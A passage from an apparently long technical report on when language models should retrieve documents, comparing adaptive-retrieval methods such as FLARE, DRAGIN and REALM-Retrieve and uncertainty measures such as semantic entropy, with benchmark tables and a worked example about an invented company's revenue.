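|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 42.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

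FLARE scored higher than always retrieving on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and lower on the other four datasets. The 2WikiMultihopQA result agrees with the original paper, where FLARE had its largest lead on that dataset. HotpotQA also has multi-step questions, but FLARE did worse there than a single search, even though it ran four searches per question.

An earlier test by Su and colleagues was even less favourable to FLARE. On three open models and four datasets, FLARE scored lower than searching once in 11 of the 12 combinations. With two of the models it averaged only 0.3 to 1.3 searches per question, so a higher threshold might have helped. Yao and colleagues report identical FLARE scores on the three datasets the papers share, so the scores probably don't come from two separate tests.

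### What a perfect decision would gain

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also calculated the score of an ideal system that searches only when the model would otherwise be wrong. This makes it possible to work out how often a search helps and how often it does harm. Call an answer rescued if it is wrong without the search and right with it, and spoiled if the reverse is true. Then

ideal score = never-retrieve score + rescued = always-retrieve score + spoiled

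On Natural Questions, the ideal score is 60.8%, compared with 44.6% for never searching and 49.6% for always searching. Searching therefore corrected 16.2% of the answers (60.8 − 44.6) and made 11.2% wrong (60.8 − 49.6). *Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) proves that a perfect decision beats the better of the two fixed rules by the smaller of these shares.

The next table compares this maximum with the gain from one simple measure, maximum token entropy. The model drafts an answer without documents, and if the entropy of its least certain token is too high, the software searches once and the model answers again.

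| Dataset | Rescued | Spoiled | Largest possible gain | Gain from maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 16.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD | 18.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| TriviaQA | 10.0 | 12.6 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 18.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.2 |
| HotpotQA | 17.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| MuSiQue | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.8 | −0.6 |

On average, maximum entropy gained 0.4 points out of a possible 8.2. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures consistently outperform constant retrieval, but the advantage is small on every dataset except TriviaQA, where constant retrieval does more harm than good.

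### What each method costs

Counting calls to the model measures computation only roughly, because some calls are much longer than others. For the Natural Questions dataset, *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of arithmetic operations each method needs per question. The other columns below are averages over the six datasets.

| Method | Right answers (%) | Model calls | Searches | Operations (trillions) |
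|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve | 38.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | not given |
| Maximum entropy | 39.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 27 |
| FLARE | 37.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 97 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 40.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 22 |
| IRCoT | 39.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | not given |
| DRAGIN | 41.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 261 |
| SeaKR | 37.8 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 350 |
| Rowen (second-model version) | 37.5 | 32.4 | 7.8 | 1,865 |

FLARE used more than three times as much computation as maximum entropy and got fewer answers right. DRAGIN had the highest average because it did well on the multi-step datasets. Its average across the three one-fact datasets was slightly below that of maximum entropy, and it did slightly worse than a single search on Natural Questions and SQuAD. Adaptive-RAG's computation in the last column is low because it usually chose one search on Natural Questions, but it made 5.2 model calls per question on 2WikiMultihopQA.

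Some of the uncertainty measures also require a lot of computation. One of the more accurate, EigValLaplacian, compares several sampled answers with one another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues list it at 1.8 model calls on Natural Questions, but Marina and colleagues estimate that it needs 105 trillion operations, slightly more than FLARE.

### Can the methods tell what the model knows?

Adaptive retrieval is supposed to work by recognising which questions the model can already answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this ability, which they call self-knowledge, separately from the final answers. They recorded whether Llama answered each question correctly without a search, then checked whether each method's uncertainty score was higher for the questions Llama got wrong. They report the result as AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

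| Method | One-fact datasets | Multi-step datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.62–0.71 | 0.62–0.69 |
| FLARE | 0.57–0.59 | 0.51–0.62 |
| DRAGIN | 0.52–0.58 | 0.46–0.51 |
| SeaKR | 0.64–0.78 | 0.37–0.56 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.49–0.58 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Rowen (all versions) | 0.43–0.49 | 0.41–0.51 |

DRAGIN answered the multi-step questions well even though its uncertainty score was no better than chance at separating the questions Llama could answer from the rest. It got 45.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 43.0% on HotpotQA and 13.4% on MuSiQue. IRCoT, which searches after every sentence regardless of doubt, got 45.4%, 43.8% and 13.8%. These results suggest that DRAGIN's gains on these questions came mostly from having the model reason in steps while the software searches for new facts along the way, which both methods do.

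The developers' experiments partly support this explanation. In a test with Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA, Su and colleagues kept DRAGIN's timing and changed only the query. Exact match was 26.2 with FLARE's type of query and 31.4 with DRAGIN's. When Yao and colleagues made SeaKR search at every step instead of deciding when to search, exact match fell by only 0.2 to 2.4 points.

Timing may still matter within an answer. The self-knowledge test gives each question a single label, so it doesn't measure whether a method searched at the right sentence. Su and colleagues compared timing methods on a different dataset, the IIRC dataset, while holding the type of query fixed. DRAGIN's timing scored 18.7, compared with 17.1 for searching at every sentence. With a different model, Vicuna 13B, the scores were 19.6 and 10.3. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) reports that random timing lowered F1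 by 8.5% in models trained to reason at length.

The yes-or-no verdicts in the self-knowledge test also call for caution. Rowen's verdicts marked almost no question as needing a search, yet its pipeline averaged seven to ten searches per question, so the verdicts can't be a record of what Rowen did when it answered.

### How reliable the comparison is

With 500 questions, the standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500), where *p* is the method's true accuracy. At 50% accuracy it is 2.2 points, the same as in FLARE's original tests, and at 10% it is 1.3 points. The team got similar estimates by resampling the questions.

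The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the errors were independent, the difference between two scores near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. FLARE's lead over always retrieving would then be 1.2 standard errors on TriviaQA and 1.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and its deficit on SQuAD would be 2.6. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because the methods answered the same questions, but only the SQuAD result is clearly more than luck.

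The setup also put FLARE at a disadvantage. Each pipeline kept its original prompts and settings, whereas the uncertainty measures used a classifier trained on questions from the same dataset. The team tried five kinds of classifier and reported the best. When they tuned the pipelines on each dataset too, FLARE rose from 23.8% to 28.8% on SQuAD, from 45.0% to 46.2% on Natural Questions and from 9.0% to 10.6% on MuSiQue. It still scored lower than always retrieving on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in the prompts rather than in retrieval.

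The scoring rule matters most for Rowen, which got 49.4% on Natural Questions when an answer only had to contain the right words, but 0.2% on exact match, presumably because its answers were long. On all six datasets, the choice of rule doesn't change whether FLARE beats always retrieving.

### Deciding from the question alone

Marina and colleagues asked whether a system needs to measure the model's uncertainty at all. They trained classifiers on 27 features, most of them facts about the question, such as the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and places it names, the number of links those people and places have in the database Wikidata, and whether the question asks for a comparison or a count. Looking up these features takes almost no computation. Most of the researchers belong to the group that ran the 2025 comparison, and they reused its results for the other methods, so their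 study extends that work and is not an independent replication.

The classifier based on page views got 38.5% of the answers right on average, about the same as always retrieving. It chose to search on 15% of the TriviaQA questions and on 84% to 100% of those in each other dataset, so it may have learned little more than which dataset a question came from. A rule that never searches on TriviaQA and always searches elsewhere would score 38.8%, slightly better than the page-view classifier and half a percentage point below maximum entropy.

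A single search was not enough on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the best individual feature reached 38.4% and DRAGIN reached 45.6%. The paper also concludes that external features outperform uncertainty measures on complex questions. The clearest support comes from MuSiQue, where a combination of features scored 12.2% and the best uncertainty measures in the comparison scored 10.6%, a difference of eight questions.

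### Later tests with larger models

All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) reports that larger models give more reliable uncertainty estimates. Its evidence is that they answer more accurately at the same rank of uncertainty, which could reflect greater knowledge instead. Dong and colleagues found almost no difference between Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. In both, low confidence predicted whether a Wikipedia passage would correct or spoil an answer, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

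Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same six datasets. They could not have run FLARE, because none of the three services supplied usable token probabilities. Instead, they asked each model to state its confidence and searched when the stated confidence fell below a threshold. This policy had an average F1, here a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always retrieving. Only three of the 18 differences between the two policies were statistically significant, and one of those favoured always retrieving. Asking for confidence first also raised token use by 28%.

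When *HALT* (2026) re-ran FLARE on samples of 1,000 questions, FLARE did better the more it searched. Exact match rose on every dataset as the threshold increased from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.5. Those thresholds are too low to show whether the gains level off, as they did in the original experiments. *HALT*'s DRAGIN result reveals little about DRAGIN, because attention weights were unavailable and *HALT* used FLARE with a threshold of 0.6 instead.

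Dong and colleagues provide the most useful guide to when selective retrieval is worth building. They compared confidence-based retrieval with simple policies under the same limit on the average number of passages per question. When the software searched a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer, retrieving five passages spoiled only 2% to 4% of the answers. Selective retrieval beat the simple policies by at most 1.1 points once the limit allowed a passage for every question. When it searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, retrieval spoiled many more answers, and selective retrieval gained up to 5.1 points.

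Deciding when to retrieve also takes time, because the model has to draft an answer before the software can measure its confidence. In the 2025 test, a system choosing between no passage and one passage had to skip the search for roughly 73% to 96% of questions before it became faster than always retrieving one.

Searching the right company's 10-K is probably more like searching the small pool, because the filing usually contains the figure. For questions about a single figure, always searching may therefore be simpler than deciding when to search, and at least as accurate. A firm can check this by answering a few hundred questions with and without the search, then counting how many wrong answers the search corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong.

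## Reasoning models and search agents that decide when to look things up

In FLARE and most of the other methods in the 2025 comparison, separate software decides when to search. Developers have since moved much of that decision into the model by teaching reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to call tools. A developer describes a search tool in the prompt, and the model can then call it at any point with a query it writes itself. The software pauses the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues and may search again. A system that works this way is called a search agent. OpenAI, for example, advertises GPT-6 Astra for browsing and for multi-step work across code, browsers and professional software.

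FLARE is a poor fit for these models. They can write 12,000 to 25,000 tokens on one question, according to *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, so a rule that searches whenever one token has a low probability would interrupt them constantly. FLARE also needs the probability of every token, which many commercial interfaces don't supply.

### Which models still give token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can read its token probabilities. For commercial models, access to these probabilities depends on the model and the settings. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* warns only that support for request settings can differ, particularly for newer reasoning models. Posts on the company's developer forum give more detail, and Sah and colleagues' 2026 test covers three other models.

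| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| Open models on the user's own hardware | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason first | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | With reasoning switched off, but not with structured output |
| GPT-5.3 (chat version) | No |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 | None that Sah and colleagues could use |

The GPT-4.1 entry comes from a user's working request in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. The thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, from January 2026, describes the restriction on structured output, a setting that forces answers into a fixed format such as a table of figures. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, from March, a user quotes the GPT-5.3 error message that reasoning models don't support the feature. These reports predate GPT-6, and support has varied between releases, so a firm should send a test request to the model it plans to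 use.

Probabilities for the final answer would be less informative after long reasoning. If the model settles on "$412 million" while reasoning, it will probably give "412" a high probability when it copies the figure into its answer, even if the figure had a low probability at first.

### A score for each reasoning step

*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* describes REALM-Retrieve, a system that measures doubt without token probabilities. A small classifier first divides the model's reasoning into steps. Each step completes one inference before the model turns to a new sub-question or changes its approach. The average step has 127 tokens, compared with 23 for a sentence. The software then scores each step:

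step uncertainty = 0.40 × stated doubt + 0.35 × entity entropy + 0.25 × disagreement

To measure stated doubt, the software prompts the model to rate its confidence that its current conclusion is correct, from 0 to 100. The paper describes dividing the reply by 100, but this gives a score that rises with confidence. To make the score rise with doubt, the software must also subtract the result from 1, so a reply of 32 becomes 0.68.

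Entity entropy measures how well the document collection covers the names in the step. The software looks up each person, place or organisation, converts the keyword-match scores into a probability *p*, and adds up −*p* log *p*. The team intends the result to be high when coverage is thin or ambiguous. But −*p* log *p* is close to zero when *p* is, so a company that the collection barely mentions might not raise the score.

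The software measures disagreement at important steps, which it recognises by words such as "therefore". At each of these steps, the model samples three alternative continuations and the software measures how far they agree.

The two cases below again use Norvale Tools, the invented company whose 10-K reports revenue of $398 million. We assume entity entropy is 0.80 in both.

| | Stated doubt | Entity entropy | Disagreement | Step uncertainty |
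|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure model writes $412 million | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Confident model writes $412 million | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Entity entropy doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it gives the system some chance of checking a confident error. But the other two signals make up 65% of the weight, and both are low when the model generates a wrong figure with high confidence.

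A small neural network combines this score with the question, the current step and a record of earlier searches, and the software searches if the network's output exceeds 0.65. The team trained this network with a reward equal to the F1 of the final answer (its word overlap with the reference answer) minus penalties for each search and for delay. Another small network produces the query. The software inserts the most relevant retrieved sentences between two steps and prompts the model to continue.

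In the paper's example, the model has to name the director of the Best Picture winner from the year the Berlin Wall fell. The model recalls the year, 1989, with a stated doubt of 0.31, and the software doesn't search. The software searches when the model reaches the film, *Driving Miss Daisy*, where stated doubt is 0.68 and entity entropy is 0.81, and again for the director. IRCoT, which searches after every sentence, runs four searches on the same question.

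### What better timing gained

The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on three sets of multi-step questions. Search-R1, the strongest competitor in the table, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write its own search calls. The last two columns are averages per question on MuSiQue.

| Method | MuSiQue F1 | HotpotQA F1 | 2WikiMultihopQA F1 | Searches | Seconds |
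|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7 | 51.2 | 47.3 | 0 | 12.4 |
| Single retrieval | 59.4 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 1.0 | 13.2 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 3.4 | 18.7 |
| Search-R1 | 66.8 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 71.8 | 69.7 | 1.8 | 14.1 |

REALM-Retrieve scored 9.0 to 11.8 points higher than a single search and took about a second longer on MuSiQue. FLARE did better in this evaluation than in the 2025 comparison, where it scored below a single search on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue. IRCoT, which doesn't measure the model's uncertainty, still beat FLARE on every dataset.

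Removing one signal at a time lowered F1 on MuSiQue by 2.8 points for stated doubt, 2.1 for entity entropy and 0.9 for disagreement. REALM-Retrieve's lead over IRCoT grew from 3.2 points on questions that need two facts to 8.4 points on those that need four. A single search did better than REALM-Retrieve on 12% of the questions, mostly simple ones.

The comparison somewhat favours REALM-Retrieve, because the team trained its search policy on questions like those in the test, while FLARE and IRCoT had no such training. A policy trained on HotpotQA scored 68.9 on MuSiQue, which is probably the fairer figure and is still higher than Search-R1's.

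The paper overstates its speed improvement. It reports that each search added 0.66 seconds, a 3.2-fold improvement over an unoptimised version. But 1.8 searches added 1.7 seconds in total, or 0.94 seconds each, which makes the improvement about 2.2-fold.

The paper also gives an F1 of 68.9 for OpenAI's o1, although its results tables don't include that model. The software could not stop o1 to ask how confident it was, so a small network estimated from the text how much doubt o1 would have stated. OpenAI doesn't show customers o1's raw reasoning, so it is unclear how the software could have divided it into steps.

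The team also examined 847 questions that the system got wrong. In 43%, the collection lacked the necessary information; in 31%, a search interrupted the model while it was still exploring approaches; and in 26%, the query was poor. For a firm that searches company filings, a complete collection would reduce the first kind of error, but a filing from the wrong year could still mislead the model.

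### Searching because of the wording

Commercial search agents decide internally when to search, so outsiders can judge those decisions only by what the models do. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions, giving each model its developer's own search tool. Half were "outside-knowledge" questions about news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models had probably not seen in training, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. The other half were "inside-knowledge" questions with widely known answers, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question also offered the option "not enough information".

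The study summarises each model's choices in two scores, both between −1 and 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the outside-knowledge questions:

(searched and answered correctly − failed to search) ÷ number of questions

A model that answers correctly without searching, and gives a sound reason, neither gains nor loses. A search that doesn't lead to the right answer also counts as neutral, since the search engine may be at fault. The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the inside-knowledge questions:

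(answered correctly without searching − searched or abstained) ÷ number of questions

Here a correct answer earns credit only if another language model judges that the stated reason matches a reference explanation. The study also split the outside-knowledge questions by whether they contained a time cue, such as a year, "recent" or "latest".

| | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
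| Searched, inside knowledge | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Searched, outside knowledge | 92% | 90% | 20% |
| – with a time cue | 98% | 99% | 34% |
| – without a time cue | 82% | 77% | 2% |
| Net Awareness Score | 0.72 | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Knowledge Integrity Score | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash because the test software recorded a search for every response, whether or not one took place. It also leaves out Claude 3.5 Haiku because its search counts could not be verified.

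Time cues appeared in 117 of the 200 outside-knowledge questions but only one of the 200 inside-knowledge questions, so a program with no knowledge would have looked selective if it searched whenever it found a time cue. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast looked highly selective on the full set of questions, but without cues their Net Awareness Scores fell to 0.58 and 0.57.

Time cues don't fully explain when the models search, because both still searched on about 80% of the outside-knowledge questions without them, and on only 1% of the inside-knowledge questions. That difference could reflect some ability to distinguish what they learned in training. It could also come from other features of the wording, since an exact price change in a particular city sounds like news even without a date. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare versions of the same questions with and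 without the cues.

The prompt may also have contributed. It told Grok 4 Fast to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, which would encourage it to look for time cues. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of a mistake, yet it showed the same pattern, so the prompt can't be the only cause.

Mistral Small failed in a different way. It didn't search on 152 of the outside-knowledge questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information", although its search tool could have found the answer. When it did search, it was right in 38 of 39 cases.

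These are older, mostly small models, and each answered every question only once. The result still suggests a simple precaution for financial questions. A model may answer "What is Norvale's revenue?" from memory because the question has no time cue. A firm can add the fiscal year to the question or require a search whenever the answer is a figure.

### Training a model to search only when it helps

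Developers can also use training to change when a model searches. The usual reward for a correct final answer is poorly suited to this, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer and a needless search carries no penalty. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (Sun, Wu and Mao, 2026) added a reward for each decision along the way.

Their method first measures how token probabilities relate to accuracy. Before training, the model wrote 32 conclusions at each of 50,000 points in its reasoning. The team fitted a curve that converts the average −log *p* of the tokens into an expected accuracy, which they call reliability. During training, the model rewrites its conclusion several times at each step, and the software uses the curve to estimate reliability there:

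reward for not searching = reliability − a fixed reference level

reward for searching = reliability with the retrieved passages − reliability without them

With a reference level of 0.6, for instance, going ahead at a reliability of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.3, and going ahead at 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.3. A search that raises reliability from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.4, while one that raises it from 0.90 to 0.92 gives almost no reward. The software averages these rewards over the whole answer, multiplies the average by 0.2, and adds the result to the rewards for a correct answer and for following the required format.

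On seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model searched 6.8% less than one trained with HiPRAG, the best earlier method, and averaged 69.3% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the HiPRAG model. It ran 20.9% fewer searches on one-fact questions but 6.6% more on multi-step questions. Each training step took 14.6% longer, but the trained model needs no extra computation when it answers.

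The curve gives average accuracy at each level of confidence, so it can't show which confident answers are wrong. If the model gives a high probability to a false conclusion, this training rewards it for not checking. In a field where confident errors are common, a firm would need to measure the curve on its own questions before relying on it.

### Fetching documents ahead of need

Active retrieval usually makes the user wait, because the model stops writing during each search. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) starts the search before the model reaches the doubtful word. A small network uses the model's internal activations and attention to predict whether token entropy will cross a threshold within the next 10 tokens. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.66 for a prediction from the current entropy alone.

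When the network is confident, it gives about 8.7 tokens of warning. At 48 milliseconds per token, that leaves roughly 420 milliseconds for the search. The system can wait for up to five of those tokens to get a clearer query, so that "The main cause of the" can become "The main cause of the 2008 financial crisis". If the documents arrive late, the model stops and waits as usual.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the system cut the average time per answer by 43.5%, from 9.2 seconds with ordinary blocking searches to 5.2 seconds. Exact match on HotpotQA fell from 69.2 to 68.7. FLARE took 6.8 seconds and scored 65.9. With early fetching switched off, the system took 7.8 seconds, so about a third of the time saved came from other changes, such as skipping searches when earlier documents already covered the topic.

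The method needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with closed commercial models. It also predicts the same kind of uncertainty that FLARE detects, so it makes searches faster but doesn't help catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

### When the evidence arrives and the error stays

A model can give a wrong answer even when its search finds the right document. Sun and colleagues give the example of a question about the father of the singer who recorded *Je dis aime*. The HiPRAG model's search returned passages about the right singer, Matthieu Chedid, and about another singer, Thomas Dutronc. The model correctly identified Chedid as the singer but named Dutronc's father as his.

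*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), cites research showing that models can accept coherent evidence against their beliefs but favour evidence that agrees with them. Other studies in the survey found that models use a passage less well when it is in the middle of a long prompt, and that a model may write later sentences that support an early mistake, even though it can recognise the mistake when shown it separately.

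A retrieved document can make a model more certain even when it has nothing to do with the question. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested seven uncertainty measures on two 7-billion-parameter models. One measure, predictive entropy, is the average −log probability of several sampled answers, so a lower value means the model is more certain. For Llama 2 on a question set called PopQA, it fell from 1.29 to 1.11 when the team added an irrelevant document, and to 0.34 when they added relevant ones.

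The team then looked at questions on which Llama 2 gave the same wrong answer with and without retrieved documents. A useful measure should rise in these cases, but across four measures and three datasets, scores rose only 7% to 48% of the time. These cases don't all involve a contradiction, because the search may have returned nothing useful. But when the team supplied documents known to be relevant, the average score on PopQA still didn't rise for any of the seven measures.

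Suppose a model gives Norvale's revenue as $412 million without searching, then retrieves the 10-K, which reports $398 million, and still answers $412 million. Its uncertainty score may fall after the search. For a firm that sends only uncertain answers to an analyst, this is worse than having no signal because it makes a manual check less likely.

Soudani and colleagues propose a correction that takes the document into account. A separate fact-checking model rates from 0 to 1 how well the document supports the answer, and the software multiplies the uncertainty score by

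1.20 − 0.05 × *E* − 0.05 × *R*₁ − 0.90 × *R*₂

*E* measures whether the answers with and without the document agree, *R*₁ is the document's support for the answer given without it, and *R*₂ is its support for the final answer. If the answer stays the same, the multiplier is 0.20 when the document fully supports it and 1.15 when the document doesn't support it at all. The correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy, a measure that groups sampled answers by meaning, from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

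However, multiplying an uncertainty score that is already close to zero barely changes it. If the score for "$412 million" is 0.01, the correction raises it only to 0.0115. In such cases, the fact-checking model's rating is more useful on its own than as an adjustment to the language model's confidence.

Searching again may not help either. Lin and colleagues distinguish missing knowledge, which calls for more retrieval, from a conflict between sources, which calls for comparing them or passing the question to a person. In the Norvale case, another search would probably return the same 10-K, so the software has to compare the figure in the answer with the one in the filing.

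## How semantic entropy compares several answers to one question

Software that doesn't have the right filing to check a figure against can still ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Semantic entropy, the best-known method of this kind, measures how much the answers differ in meaning rather than wording.

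### Doubt about wording and doubt about meaning

Token probabilities mix doubt about wording with doubt about facts. Suppose a model always gives the revenue of Norvale Tools, the invented company, as $398 million, but is equally likely to begin with "Revenue was", "Sales came to", "Norvale reported" or "The company took in". Each sentence has a probability of 0.25, so the entropy over the four sentences is ln 4, or 1.39. Now suppose the model always begins with "Revenue was" but splits its probability evenly over four different figures. The entropy is again 1.39, but the doubt is now about the revenue, not the wording.

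To separate the two cases, software has to add up the probabilities of sentences that mean the same thing. The four sentences about $398 million then form one group with a probability of 1 and an entropy of 0. The four different figures remain four groups, and their entropy stays at 1.39.

### SelfCheckGPT, the forerunner

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) showed that repeated sampling can expose errors without token probabilities or documents. They had text-davinci-003, the model in FLARE's original tests, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences partly or wholly wrong. The model then wrote 20 more passages on each subject at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. In the most accurate version, gpt-3.5-turbo judged whether each of the 20 passages supported each original sentence. A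 sentence's score was the share of passages that didn't support it.

SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. The best measure based on token probabilities scored 87.5, and a random ranking scored 73.0. On the harder test of finding wholly false sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for a random ranking. Replacing the model's 20 additional samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score to 65.3.

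The method is also expensive. A typical passage had eight sentences, so checking it took 20 extra passages and 160 judgements.

### From ten answers to one number

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) address a narrower problem, which they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so they change when only the random seed changes. For example, when asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gives the right one and sometimes a closely related wrong one.

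The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second language model makes this judgement, with the question in view, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups.

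If *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, replaces *P*(*c*) with the share of samples in the group. It performed about as well in the team's tests and works with commercial models that don't supply token probabilities.

Suppose a model answers the question about Norvale's revenue ten times. Six answers give $412 million, three give $398 million and one gives $405 million. The discrete version gives

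−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Semantic entropy is measured in nats here because the calculation uses natural logarithms. For ten samples, it ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when no two agree. A system with a cut-off of, say, 0.5 would flag this question. The score doesn't show which figure is right, and in this case the largest group of answers is wrong.

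If all ten answers give $412 million, they form one group with a probability of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0. A model that correctly answered $398 million ten times would get the same score.

The result also depends on how strictly the second model groups the answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. The same could happen with "$398 million" and "$398.2 million", but a looser rule might merge figures that an accountant would keep apart.

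### The original experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedical questions (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP), with 400 test questions from each. They used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, averaged 0.691. The average was 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

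The discrete version of semantic entropy was also tested on biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4. Software split the text into 150 claims and wrote six questions about each, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Forty-five of the claims were wrong. Semantic entropy again identified them better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required 18 extra answers per claim.

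The team left out the passages that accompany some of the datasets, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. These results therefore apply to answers from memory.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's main answer. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors where the answers varied in meaning, using four models and two question sets.

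Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, which is mostly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It can fall below 0.5 because a repeated error has an entropy near zero, while some right answers vary a little and are therefore rated as more likely to be wrong. The low scores are partly due to how the team selected these errors, which was by the same kind of agreement that semantic entropy measures. But token probabilities, which played no part in the selection, also did poorly, at 0.46 to 0.63.

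Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but their self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Semantic entropy may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Asking another developer's model may expose an error that ten more samples from the first model would repeat. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A second model would help less with Norvale if both models had learned the preliminary figure from the same news articles.

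### Weaker results on newer models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from newer open models. The table gives the average AUROC over eight question-answering datasets. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were on average. The version of SelfCheckGPT shown uses a small model trained to recognise contradictions. The semantic entropy probe is a substitute for semantic entropy that needs less computation and reads the model's internal activations.

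| Detector | Extra answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
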